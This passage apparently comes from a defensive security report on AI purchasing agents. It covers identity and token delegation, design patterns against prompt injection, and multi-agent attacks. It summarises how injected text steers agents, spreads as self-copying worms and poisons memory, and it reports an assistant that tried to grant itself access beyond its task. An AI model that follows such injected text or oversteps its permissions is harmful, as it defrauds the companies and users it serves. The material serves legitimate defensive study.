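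The design has other gaps. Somebody has to write the policies, and a carelessly written policy can allow a harmful payment or block a legitimate one. The planner treats the descriptions of its tools as trusted, so a poisoned description could still affect the plan. The guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when protected agents pass messages to each other.

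Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder to protect. The company might need one if its accounting program has no connector. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner prepare for every screen it might meet before it saw any. The average plan needed 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance with five attempts at each task, but only 28% with one. An assistant that makes payments can't safely retry, because a failed attempt may already have sent money.

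Policies are also less useful when an agent works by clicking on a screen, because a click at a certain position might do anything, while a command such as "send this payment" is clear enough to check against a policy. Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker could use misleading images or notices to make the agent follow a harmful branch of its own plan, a technique they call branch steering. Checking the screen in two different ways did not reliably prevent it.

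### Simpler design patterns

Some companies don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including the one CaMeL uses, and apply them to ten kinds of agent. The table shows how the patterns apply to the purchasing assistant.

| Pattern | Use in the purchasing assistant | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns the manager's request into one of a few fixed actions and never receives the result | It can't read invoices at all |
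| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it opens any email | An email can change the contents of a planned call, such as the amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each email and returns only a yes or no, or a number | An email can get itself counted as an invoice or state a false amount |
| Dual LLM | One model handles invoice details by reference, while a model without tools reads the emails | An email can corrupt its own details |
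| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | An email can corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It doesn't protect against hostile text in the data the agent retrieves |

Map-reduce is especially suitable for processing invoices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. In a careless design, instructions in one hostile file could make the agent send other files to an attacker. If a separate model examines each file and can answer only yes or no, the worst a hostile file can do is pass as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a fake one.

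All these patterns work by giving up flexibility. They can't guarantee protection against prompt injection if a manager can tell the assistant to "sort out whatever the supplier is asking for".

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company that buys an agent may have no say in its internal design, but it can still decide what the agent has access to. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

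- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example of an agent with all three is an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. The purchasing assistant also has all three, since it reads supplier email, consults company records and orders payments. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

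The Rule of Two is easy to remember, and a manager can apply it without knowing how models work, but it leaves some risks in place. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "Safe", although the rule is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. For example, an agent that reads strangers' email and can send messages, but has no access to private data, could still send a fraudster's messages to the company's customers. The rule also doesn't cover mistakes an agent makes when no attacker is involved.

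The company could satisfy the rule by dividing the work between two sessions. In the first, a model reads each email and fills in a form with a supplier chosen from a list, an invoice number and an amount. The model can't see company records or do anything except complete the form. In the second, an agent compares the forms with the company's orders and pays the matching invoices to the accounts on file. The paying agent never receives the fraudster's sentence, because the form has no field that could hold it. The form needs strict limits, because a box for "other comments" would let the sentence through.

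Shared memory can undermine this arrangement, because a note saved in the reading session can carry the fraudster's text into the paying session. The paying session would then have all three properties, even though each session looks acceptable by itself. To prevent this, the company would have to give the sessions separate memories or treat every shared note as an untrustworthy input.

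## Agent identity, permissions and delegated actions

A company can limit what its purchasing assistant does only if the payment service can identify which program is making a request and on whose authority. Many companies lose that information when they first connect an agent, because the quickest way is to let it use an existing login. Better methods mostly rely on identity standards that predate AI agents. These methods can restrict the assistant to small payments to one supplier, but they can't establish whether the manager it acts for wanted a particular payment.

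### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

Identity specialists distinguish identification (which person or program is making a request), authentication (proof of that identity) and authorisation (what that person or program may do). When an agent uses a person's login, the system identifies and authenticates the agent as that person and gives it that person's permissions.

According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, if the assistant uses the manager's login, an investigator can't distinguish its orders from hers or tell whether it took an unexpected route to finish its task. The assistant can also reach everything she can, including files unrelated to purchasing. And the manager could deny an order she placed, because the company can't prove the assistant didn't place it. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation. NIST's *Back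 to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, says the same thing happens when employees run an agent on their own computers under their own accounts.

A shared service account, a login for software instead of a person, hides who asked an agent to act. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that a team connects through an existing service account to save time. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix". The log would show only the service account, which other programs might also use, not the employee whose request led to each change.

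Bradshaw's case is hypothetical, but Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which a milder version happened. An assistant was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. With an administrator's account, it might have succeeded, and the change would have looked legitimate.

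An API key is a string of characters that gives anyone who has it access to a service, so it doesn't prove who is using it. NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Credentials that expire within minutes limit the damage from a leak. A company can also bind a credential to a secret key on one machine, so a stolen copy won't work elsewhere.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that an agent doing a job for the business should act under its own identity. An agent doing a task for one person should also have its own identity, but each request should carry that person's identity too, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. A program that sorts all incoming supplier email belongs in the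 first group, while the purchasing assistant, which pays invoices at the manager's request, belongs in the second.

### NIST's concept paper and ten tenets

NIST began work on these problems in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. Booth and colleagues proposed to apply existing identity standards to agents in five areas:

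- identifying agents, so that access systems can distinguish them from people
- authorising them, with rules based on the agent's identity
- linking an agent to the user who delegated authority to it
- logging what each agent does
- tracking where prompts and data came from, so that the company can take their source into account before an agent acts.

The last area is unusual for an identity project and directly relevant to prompt injection. If an order were marked as depending on a stranger's email, the payment service could apply a stricter rule.

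Much of the concept paper consists of questions, several of them hard. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and what happens when an agent combines data from several sources into an answer the user has no right to see. For example, a manager might be allowed to read individual invoices but not the company's total spending on a confidential project, which the agent could calculate from the invoices.

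Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference the NCCoE had received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and more of them favoured extensions.

These responses helped to shape ten principles that NIST published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets together ask organisations to:

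- treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it
- keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable
- involve people when the stakes rise
- separate what the agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try
- record its actions in a log that it can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

Most of this would be good advice for any software. Separating permissions from decisions is more specific to agents, because an ordinary payment program doesn't decide what to try next. In the purchasing assistant, the model can propose any payment, but separate software determines whether it goes ahead, and that software always gives the same answer to the same request. NIST treats the tenets as a set and holds that stopping a confused deputy takes several of them at once.

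The tenets are design goals, and a company can't yet buy a product that NIST has tested against them. Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples. It accepts comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

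### One delegation, step by step

Suppose the manager wants the assistant to pay a small bill. She may spend up to €10,000 per purchase, but for this task she lets the assistant pay one office supplier up to €500 in total during the next 15 minutes. The assistant may also read that supplier's invoices. It delegates the reading to a second agent, or sub-agent, which may do nothing else.

The company can set this up with OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without knowing that person's password. The program receives a token instead, which in this example is a digitally signed message listing what its holder may do. An authorisation server issues the tokens. An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another with different terms. The exchange could work as follows:

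1. The manager signs in, and the authorisation server issues a token that identifies her. This is the subject token, because she is the person on whose authority the assistant will act.
2. The assistant authenticates with its own credential and receives an actor token, which identifies it as the party that will act.
3. The assistant sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for a new token for the payment service, limited to this supplier and €500.
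4. The server checks that the manager may order such payments, that the assistant may act for her, and that she has approved these terms. It then issues the new token.
5. The assistant sends the token to the payment service with each order. The service verifies the signature, the audience and the expiry time, then compares the order with the terms.

The new token has six important parts.

| Part | Content in this example | What it guards against |
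|---|---|---|
| Subject | The manager | Orders with no responsible person |
| Actor | The purchasing assistant | Confusion between her orders and its orders |
| Audience | The payment service | Use of the token at another service |
| Scope | Ordering payments | Changes to supplier records |
| Payment details | One supplier's account on file, €500 in total | Other payees and larger sums |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Use of a stolen token the next day |

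Token exchange alone doesn't provide the payment details. An OAuth scope is normally a short label such as "payments", which is too coarse to express a limit on one supplier. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, lets a program ask for a specific action on a specific resource. Biometric Update recommends combining it with token exchange.

A company should also check how its software uses token exchange, because RFC 8693 permits impersonation as well as delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the manager and doesn't show the payment service that an assistant is involved. A vendor's product could therefore support the standard and still have the same problem as a borrowed login.

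The payment service has to keep a running total to enforce the €500 limit on total spending, because the token is a fixed message and can't record what the assistant has spent. If the service only compared each order with €500, an assistant that placed one €480 order per minute could spend €7,200 before the token expired.

### Why authority should shrink at each step

The sub-agent needs its own token. The assistant requests one from the authorisation server, with the invoice archive as the audience, read access as the scope, and the sub-agent as the actor. The manager is still the subject, and the token can list the assistant as an earlier actor.

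The sub-agent's effective authority should be the intersection of all the grants in the chain, meaning only what every one of them allows:

effective authority = manager's authority ∩ assistant's grant ∩ sub-agent's grant

The manager can read every invoice and order payments up to €10,000. The assistant can read one supplier's invoices and pay that supplier up to €500. The sub-agent's grant covers reading invoices but not paying them. The intersection of these permissions lets the sub-agent read only that one supplier's invoices. The lowest payment limit and the earliest expiry apply. The sub-agent's token should therefore expire no later than the assistant's, even if the assistant requested it in the fourteenth minute.

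Under this rule, nobody can pass on more authority than they have. If a fraudster deceives the sub-agent with a hostile invoice, the sub-agent may return false information, but it can't order a payment.

RFC 8693 leaves the terms of a new token to the authorisation server's policy, so it does not enforce the intersection. Under the standard, services treat earlier actors in the chain as information only and base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main contents. Because the invoice archive does not check the intersection, the server has to narrow the authority at every exchange. A carelessly configured server could give the sub-agent more authority than the assistant had, and the archive would accept the token.

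When one agent calls another, and the second calls a service, the service often receives only the second agent's credential and not the original user's limits, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post on the website of the access control vendor Permit.io. The draft standard Transaction Tokens would carry the original context through the whole chain of calls. NIST lists it among the specifications that could help ensure that authority shrinks as agents delegate it.

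Standing permissions can bypass the limits on delegated access. Suppose the sub-agent still has an account from an earlier project that can order small payments. If its software tries that account whenever the payment service refuses a delegated token, the sub-agent can do everything that any of its grants allows (the *union* of its grants). To prevent this, the company would have to remove the old permission or make the payment service accept only delegated tokens.

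### Two orders for €480

Suppose the assistant has its token and reads a hostile email. The email asks for €480, which is under the limit, and gives a new bank account. If the assistant places the order, the payment service refuses the payment because the token covers only the supplier's account on file.

A second email contains an invoice for €480 of printer paper that nobody ordered, with instructions to pay the supplier's usual account immediately without checking the order. The sender might be a dishonest supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox and plans to claim a "refund" later. The assistant complies, and the payment goes through.

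| Order during or after the 15 minutes | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €480 to the supplier, for paper it delivered | Paid | Within every limit |
| €480 to a new account | Refused | Payee not covered |
| €600 to the supplier | Refused | Above €500 |
| €480 to the supplier, after 16 minutes | Refused | Token expired |
| €480 to the supplier, ordered by the sub-agent | Refused | No permission to pay |
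| €480 to the supplier, because of the injected text | Paid | Within every limit |

The first and last orders can be identical in every field that the payment service checks, with the same subject, actor, payee and amount, and valid signatures on both. They differ only in the reason for the order, which the token doesn't contain. A control using only these fields can't block the last order without also blocking the first.

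### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy gave the confused deputy its name in 1988, using a case from a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place to save some output, the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to match each of its permissions to the purpose it was meant for.

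One way to fix Hardy's problem is to attach the user's authority to the request. The compiler would then save the user's output with the user's own permissions, so an attempt to write to the billing file would fail. Token exchange works similarly for the purchasing assistant, which has to use a grant that the manager made for one supplier instead of a general account that can pay anyone.

This works against the order to the new account, which the manager's grant doesn't cover, but not against the false invoice, which it does. The manager gave the assistant some discretion over the €500, and whoever wrote the email influenced how the assistant used that discretion. Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek likewise says in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that a manipulated agent can do something unintended without exceeding its permissions, and that the application receives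 an authorised request from a valid identity.

Neither stronger authentication nor hiding the credential from the agent changes this. Some companies protect the credential from theft with a proxy, a separate program that attaches the credential to each request so that the model never has it. But Thakker warns in Help Net Security that a proxy that adds credentials to any request the agent makes is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He recommends that the proxy have a separate identity for each agent, least privilege and a list of permitted destinations.

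Connectors create a similar risk. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth as its main method for authorising agents' access. If the accounting connector receives a token from the assistant and forwards it to a payment service that accepts it, the connector can reuse the assistant's authority for requests the assistant never made, and the log will attribute those requests to the assistant. The June 2025 edition of the MCP specification therefore requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them and forbids them from passing those tokens on to other services. A connector that needs the payment service has to get a separate token for it. However, the specification makes authorisation optional, so a connector that supports MCP may have no access checks.

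### What could stop the false invoice?

A payment service could refuse the second €480 order if it had more information than the token provides. For example, the manager could sign a statement of intent that approves paying this supplier €480 for invoice 2214. The assistant could not use that statement to pay any other invoice.

Biometric Update describes a similar procedure for an employee who wants to view a dashboard. The software shows her exactly what the agent will submit. When she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single permitted action. The receiving system accepts a matching request only once. If the connection fails and the agent repeats the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The same procedure would prevent an assistant from paying twice because of a network error.

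The manager's confirmation is useless if the agent can click the button itself. For risky requests, the article suggests requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint check or a tap on a passkey, a login credential stored on the person's device. But a passkey proves only that she was present. According to Biometric Update's report on the conference where Galluzzo spoke, Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells biometric checks, was concerned about agents that can show a valid passkey login even though nobody has verified what the user specifically wanted.

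A signed statement of intent gives the most protection when it is narrow, but narrow statements take more work to write. To sign for invoice 2214, a manager has to look at that invoice, which is the task she wanted to delegate. If she signs "pay this week's invoices" instead, she may also authorize payment of a false invoice.

A separate policy check needs less of her time. Before each payment, ordinary software could compare the invoice with the company's orders and deliveries. Nobody ordered the printer paper, so the invoice would fail the check. The policies in the CaMeL design could enforce the same rule, but a company can put a separate check in the payment service and use it with any agent. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a deterministic policy layer like this, along with agent identities and narrow credentials, among the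 most common requests in responses to NIST.

The check depends on reliable records. If the assistant can also create purchase orders, an injected instruction could make it create the order first and then pay the invoice, and the records would match. Separation of duties therefore has to cover purchase orders too. Some bills, such as legal fees, also have no delivery to confirm.

Transaction limits cap the loss from a false invoice, although they don't detect it. If each limit applies to only one token, and the assistant could get a new €500 token every 15 minutes, it could spend €16,000 in an eight-hour day without exceeding any token's limit. To prevent this, the payment service would need to enforce a daily limit for each supplier across all tokens.

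Human approval is the most popular remedy and probably the easiest to overrate. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" just to keep their work moving. It compares this to attacks that send someone repeated login requests until the person approves one. In Uber's 2022 breach, by the company's account, a contractor refused the attacker's first login requests but eventually accepted one. NIST offers no measurements of how often people wrongly approve agents' requests, and the analogy is imperfect because the contractor hadn't caused the requests he received, while the manager expects her assistant to ask about payments. That could make her less suspicious, however, because a false invoice arrives among many genuine ones.

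Attackers can also exploit approval requests. MCP's elicitation feature lets a connector ask the user for more information during a task. This is useful when two suppliers have similar names, but a malicious connector could use it to ask the manager for her password. NIST notes that the MCP specification warns against using elicitation to request sensitive information, but this won't deter an attacker.

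NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", where a person approves a series of actions in advance instead of approving each one. This reduces interruptions, but the manager has to approve the plan before the assistant has read the invoices, so she may know little about what she will be paying for.

For the purchasing assistant, it is probably best to let the policy check approve invoices that match an order and a delivery, and to send only the exceptions to the manager. She should see the supplier, the amount and the missing record in text that the payment service generates from its own data. If the assistant generated this text, an email that manipulated the assistant could also change what the manager reads.

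### Delegation between organisations

All of these methods are easiest to use when one company runs the authorisation server, the agents and the payment service. The OpenID Foundation concluded in an October 2025 white paper on agent identity that existing standards can serve agents within a single organisation, but that delegation between organisations and through long chains of agents still needs work.

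Suppose the supplier also has an agent, which offers the purchasing assistant a discount for immediate payment. The supplier's server can sign a token stating that the agent may negotiate prices. The purchasing company can verify the signature, but it can't tell whether anyone at the supplier approved this discount, how carefully the supplier protects its agents, or what "negotiate" covers. If the supplier's agent uses a third company's agent for part of the work, the purchasing company may not know the third company exists.

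Current drafts only partly address this. Transaction Tokens are meant for services within one trust domain, roughly a set of systems under common control. Another draft that NIST mentions, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, connects applications from different vendors but relies on an identity provider that they all trust. That suits a company whose staff use several products, but not agents from two companies that have no prior arrangement.

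Booth and colleagues focused the NCCoE's initial work on companies, which have more control over their agents, and excluded outside agents from untrusted sources. The NCCoE has since decided to cover consumers as well. Consumer use is harder to address because a shop has no control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared a password. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is working on credentials that would bind an agent to its user, but says the work is at an early stage.

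### Revoking authority after it has spread

Three minutes after approving the €500 grant, the manager cancels it. The authorisation server can stop issuing tokens, but the assistant and the sub-agent already have theirs. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time would accept those tokens for another 12 minutes.

The service could check every token with the authorisation server before each action. Cancellation would then take effect almost at once, but every request would be slower, and work would stop whenever the server was unavailable. A compromise is to check every payment this way and let reading permissions expire by themselves. RFC 8693 treats each exchange as a single event and creates no firm link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the assistant's token does not automatically cancel the sub-agent's. To cancel a whole chain, the company has to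 record which tokens came from which, and a supplier's server may not accept its cancellations.

Short expiry times help protect a company even if it has lost track of a token. They don't help with money that has already been sent, or with permissions that nobody remembers to withdraw. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists "orphaned" identities, which remain after a company retires an agent, and "identity drift", where an agent gains new capabilities but its authorisation stays the same. For example, an assistant that starts by comparing invoices might later receive a payment tool without anybody reviewing its original level of trust. A company can reduce both risks by naming an owner for each agent and ending the agent's access when the owner leaves or stops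 confirming that it's still needed.

### Turning a request into exact permissions

The €500 grant was precise because the manager already knew the supplier, the amount and the time limit she wanted. Most requests are less precise. If she tells the assistant to "sort out the office supplies", she may be happy for it to reorder paper, but not to change suppliers or sign a two-year contract. She might not have thought about the contract until the assistant proposed it.

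*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving identity, with credentials that describe the agent and a delegation token that ties it to a user. Software would also translate the user's ordinary-language instructions into structured permissions that people can inspect and computers can enforce.

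It makes sense to have a language model draft the rules and ordinary software apply them, since each is good at its part. But the model can make mistakes in translation. If it turns "office supplies" into permission to buy from any supplier in that category, every later check will enforce the mistake. The manager could review the rules, but may approve a long list as carelessly as a long series of requests. The model should also finish the translation before it reads any outside text, as with a plan in CaMeL.

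Narrow permissions also interrupt work. If the grant doesn't allow for a delivery charge, the assistant has to stop and ask for approval. A company that gets tired of these interruptions will probably widen the grant and lose much of the protection. No draft standard can set how much discretion an agent should have, because that depends on the task and on how much loss the company can accept.

### Who pays for the mistake?

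After the false invoice, the company can show that the manager approved a €500 grant and that the assistant used it to pay €480. This is far better evidence than a shared account would provide, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss. The manager might blame the assistant's developer, the developer might blame the company for giving an agent access to payments, and the supplier might insist that the invoice was genuine.

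Courts have long dealt with people who act for others, and they compare the evidence of a transaction with the relevant laws and policies. However, speakers at the conference that Biometric Update covered noted that those rules developed around human representatives such as estate agents. The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that credit card regulations currently give legal protection to people whose AI agents make fraudulent online purchases. A company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer might not have that protection. She expects that regulation will be needed in addition to the industry's new protocols.

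Signed tokens can establish who delegated what, and audit logs can help reconstruct what happened, but neither proves that the manager understood the permissions she granted or that the assistant interpreted them reasonably. A useful record would include the request in her own words, the permissions the software derived from it, the text she saw when she approved them, and the source of the invoice. The company could start keeping these records now, while legislators and courts decide how much weight to give them as evidence. It could also agree in its contract with the assistant's vendor who covers the loss if the agent pays the wrong bill while acting within its permissions.

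## Attacks and failures that spread between agents

Narrow tokens limit what a sub-agent can do but not what it writes in its replies. If the company divides purchasing among several agents, a fraudster who deceives one of them may reach the others through its messages. Mistakes can spread the same way without an attacker.

### Orchestrators, peers and outside agents

Suppose the company replaces its purchasing assistant with a small team of agents. The manager's request goes to an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. It has three workers: a reader that opens supplier email, a records agent that looks up and edits supplier details, and a payer that orders payments. The workers report only to the orchestrator, which picks the next step. This gives the company one place to check every message, but anyone who misleads the orchestrator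 can influence the whole team.

Agents can also work as peers, taking turns in a fixed order or writing in a shared chat. The work then doesn't depend on any single agent, but a hostile message in the shared chat reaches all of them at once.

Agents from different organisations can also work together, as when the supplier's agent offers a discount for immediate payment. Neither company can inspect the other's model, prompts or permissions.

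Protocols for connecting agents differ in similar ways. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) compares three. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent directly to another, ANP lets agents find and call each other across organisations without a central operator, and BCS coordinates them through a central service.

### What Agent2Agent authenticates

A2A lets an agent hand a task to another agent, while MCP connects an agent to its tools. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and later contributed it to a project under the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

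The exchange begins with an agent card, a file that the remote agent's owner publishes at a standard web address. The card gives the agent's name, skills, network address and login requirements, partly in ordinary language. The client agent fetches the card, logs in using the method the card specifies, such as an OAuth token or an API key, and sends the task. The client must get its credentials outside the protocol, as Red Hat (2025) explained for an earlier version of the protocol.

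Much of A2A's security is optional. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, report that the protocol requires neither authentication nor a signature on the card. *A2ABreak* (2026) describes the card as the only basis for trust in everything that follows, although the remote agent's owner writes it. The paper also notes that authentication works hop by hop. If the purchasing team asks the supplier's agent about a delivery, and that agent asks a courier's agent, the courier authenticates only the supplier's agent.

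A signature helps against a copied card that changes only the network address. As with model files, though, it doesn't make the contents safe. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about an agent's abilities, or instructions aimed at the model choosing between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore advises treating every card as untrusted input.

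The same applies to every later message. If the fraudster deceives the supplier's real agent, the agent can send the purchasing team false bank details over a properly authenticated connection, so the company still needs a separate rule for what each sender's messages may change.

Public use of A2A still seems small. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards. Companies may run many more agents on private networks, where such a survey can't find them.

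### A worker that misleads the orchestrator

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that begins when a user asks a team of agents to open a web page or file containing a fake error message. The message says that the file has to be run as a program before anyone can read it. The worker agent that opens it passes this on to the orchestrator as the result of its task, and the orchestrator then asks another worker, which can run code, to run the file. The program gives the attacker control of the computer.

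Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with up to four models from OpenAI and Google. They tried three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. Averaged across models, the malicious code ran 45% to 64% of the time in the main test, depending on the orchestrator. Three older prompt injection templates almost never worked.

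The results for GPT-4o show that testing one agent can reveal little about the security of a multi-agent system. Systems using GPT-4o never carried out the malicious action when the researchers asked for it directly, but they ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts when the request arrived through a worker's error report. In several runs, a coding agent added warnings that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

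These are 2024 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison with older injections is also limited, because Triedman and colleagues used fixed templates as the baseline, and attackers who adapt their wording do far better. The experiment is better evidence that a status report is a good disguise for an injection than that this is an entirely separate kind of attack.

In the purchasing team, the reader might report that payment will fail until somebody updates the supplier's bank account. The orchestrator could then call the records agent, which has permission to make the change. Ordinary software could prevent this by allowing only certain sequences of steps, so that a report from the reader can lead to a lookup but never to an edit. But the orchestrator would lose some useful flexibility, since part of its job is to find another route after an error.

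### Instructions that copy themselves

An attack that misleads an orchestrator harms one team, but it can go further if its text also causes each agent to pass that text on. In *Prompt Infection*, an early demonstration with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Lee and Tiwari (2024) hid a self-copying prompt in emails, documents and web pages that a chain of agents processed. When each agent received only part of the earlier conversation, an ordinary injection had difficulty spreading beyond the second agent, while the self-copying version could continue down the chain.

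They also simulated towns in which randomly paired agents talked to each other. Starting from one compromised agent, the prompt reached all 10 agents in a small town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in a larger one after about 11. The infection died out unless the prompt also manipulated the agents' memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a language model assigned. The prompt included a request for the top score, which raised GPT-4o's average rating from 1.9 to 10 out of 10.

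In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the open-source agent OpenClaw on an isolated test network. A message gets the agent to write the worm's instructions into its settings file. OpenClaw loads this file every time it starts, so the agent then runs the attacker's commands and sends the worm to other agents in shared channels.

The researchers tested five models, three routes of infection and three harmful payloads, with 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in all. They counted a trial as successful only if the worm saved itself, ran its commands after a restart and passed itself on. The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The most effective route was a recommendation to install a malicious add-on, which worked 82% of the time.

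The success rates depend partly on repeated attempts. The worm could make three attempts per trial, and its first attempt succeeded between 22% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. The worm also spread further when agents shared an add-on, averaging 4.8 hops out of a maximum of five. It averaged only 3.0 hops when each agent had to write out the text again, because the models paraphrased the instructions and weakened them.

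Running agents on different products doesn't necessarily stop this kind of attack. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) report a worm that crossed three hops between different agent frameworks without being adapted to each one. They withheld the products' names and many measurements while the developers worked on fixes, so their demonstration is better evidence that such spread is possible than of how often it would succeed.

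Attacks may also spread between agents that are not connected. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), people use separate assistants with private memories and exchange ordinary files. A poisoned report leads one assistant to save the attack in memory. When its user later asks for a new document, the assistant includes the attack, and a colleague's assistant picks it up from that document. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants, spreading through chains of up to eight hops.

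That result relies on the attacker's outside service, which receives each new document from the infected assistant and inserts a fresh copy of the attack. Without this service, the attack text degrades as assistants summarise and rewrite it. The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model. Even so, the purchasing company should treat a document from a trusted colleague as possible outside text if an assistant helped write it.

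### When does an attack keep growing?

A simple model from epidemiology helps to show how much protection a company needs. Suppose each compromised agent contacts *c* others, and the attack succeeds against each with probability *p*. On average, a compromised agent then produces this many new ones:

R = *c* × *p*

If R is above 1, the attack tends to grow. With five contacts and a 30% chance of success, R is 1.5, so the tenth generation would contain about 58 newly compromised agents on average (1.5¹⁰). A filter that halves the chance of success lowers R to 0.75, and the attack then tends to die out after compromising an average of four agents, including the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.75)).

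The table applies the model to the success rates in the OpenClaw study. Zhang and colleagues also used five contacts in their projections, a number they assumed rather than measured.

| Case | *p* | R with five contacts | Cut in *p* needed to bring R to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.30 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Most resistant model | 0.40 | 2.0 | 50% |
| All five models together | 0.63 | 3.2 | 68% |
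| Least resistant model | 0.84 | 4.2 | 76% |

A filter that halves *p* would bring R below 1 in the worked example, but not necessarily in other cases. Reducing contacts works just as well in the model. If an agent needs to exchange messages with only two others, R falls to 0.6 in the same example without any filter.

The model counts each compromised agent's contacts once, but a worm that survives restarts can keep reaching new agents. Suppose R is 0.75 per round of contacts, and the company takes two rounds to notice and clean an infected agent. That agent will have compromised 1.5 others on average, so the attack can still grow. The company should count all the contacts an agent makes before the company cleans it. Finding and cleaning infected agents twice as fast can help as much as halving *p*.

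It also assumes that each contact succeeds or fails independently. Agents that run on the same model may all be vulnerable to the same wording. An average success rate of 30% could mean that three wordings in ten work on every agent, so an attacker only has to find one of them. The attacker may also get around filters by rewording the message until *p* rises again.

Averages hide differences in how many contacts each agent has, too. If most workers contact only the orchestrator, the average is low, but a compromised orchestrator might contact twenty agents. The model also treats every contact as a new agent. In a team of ten, contacts soon overlap and the attack runs out of targets, although by then it may have compromised the whole team.

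R is an average, so a small outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1. With five independent contacts and a 30% chance of success at each, R is 1.5, but about a third of outbreaks still die out. One test in which nothing spreads is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe. Real outbreaks might also spread more slowly than the experiments suggest. Zhang and colleagues point out that other messages compete for an agent's attention in a busy channel, and that people may notice strange requests to change its settings.

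### Collusion between agents

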